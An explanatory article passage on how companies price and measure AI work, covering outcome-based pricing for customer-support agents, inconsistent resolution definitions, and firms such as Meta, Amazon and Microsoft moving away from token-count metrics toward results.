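With the audited outcome, the company pays more for a good bot but is protected from a bad one. With the looser definition, it pays the most in both cases, and the vendor profits when customers give up. Intercom, which sells customer-support software, has used the looser definition. It has charged for its AI agent by the resolution and counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help.

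Young notes that vendors of customer-service agents report resolving between roughly 40% and 85% of contacts without human involvement, but define resolution inconsistently, so a buyer can't assume that the vendor with the highest rate is best. Outcome pricing also gives a vendor a reason to seek out easy cases, just as job-training centres had a reason to enrol people who would probably have found work anyway. If the buyer alone decides which cases were solved, it has a reason to undercount them, because every failure it finds lowers its bill. The two sides could instead agree on a definition and have a third party audit a random sample.

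In a survey of software buyers by the research firm Futurum, 18.7% used outcome-based pricing, up from 15% in late 2024, while 34.1% used consumption-based pricing (Kirkpatrick, 2026, *Will the AWU Metric Drive Outcome Pricing Use by Enterprises Above 18.7%?*). These figures don't measure whether buyers got better results. Kirkpatrick places Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit between the two models because it is meant to measure completed tasks rather than business outcomes.

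### After the token leaderboards

In September 2026, Meta told its engineers in a memo that it would not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to judge their impact. 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* summarises a report on the memo by The Information. Meta asked managers to look at the quality and speed of engineers' work, and at how complex and broad their problems are. It also removed instructions to use AI for particular tasks. AI agents already helped with 93% of code changes, so managers would have learned very little from a count of who used AI.

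Meta's new criteria are closer to what the company wants, and Amazon's revised guidance likewise puts results for customers ahead of how much engineers use AI. But Meta's criteria depend on managers' judgement, and people can game them too. For example, an engineer who expects credit for complexity may build something more complicated than necessary.

Other companies have focused on cost. Microsoft limited engineers' AI spending and told them that maximising use was not the goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. Some companies want software that sends easy requests to cheaper models, as ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) reported in July. Such software can reduce the cost of a useless task without revealing that the task is useless.

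Vendors have changed their message as well. Colleen Aubrey, an AWS executive, said business leaders care about resolution rates and inventory turns rather than tokens (Knight (2026), in *Forget tokens*). Inventory turns, the number of times a year a company sells through its stock, are much harder to inflate than token counts, but they also depend on prices, demand and suppliers. A company would need a holdout group to know how much AI had contributed.

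There is little public evidence of what these changes have achieved. In June, leaders at one consulting firm were still asking whether they got value from their AI spending, according to leaked audio described in *The AI tokenmaxxing party is crashing over spiraling costs* (Martindale, 2026). *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that a team at AWS took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week, but that speed doesn't show that the new guidance works. To find out, Amazon or Meta could have introduced its new rules in some divisions a few months before others and compared the amount of padding and the quality of the code.
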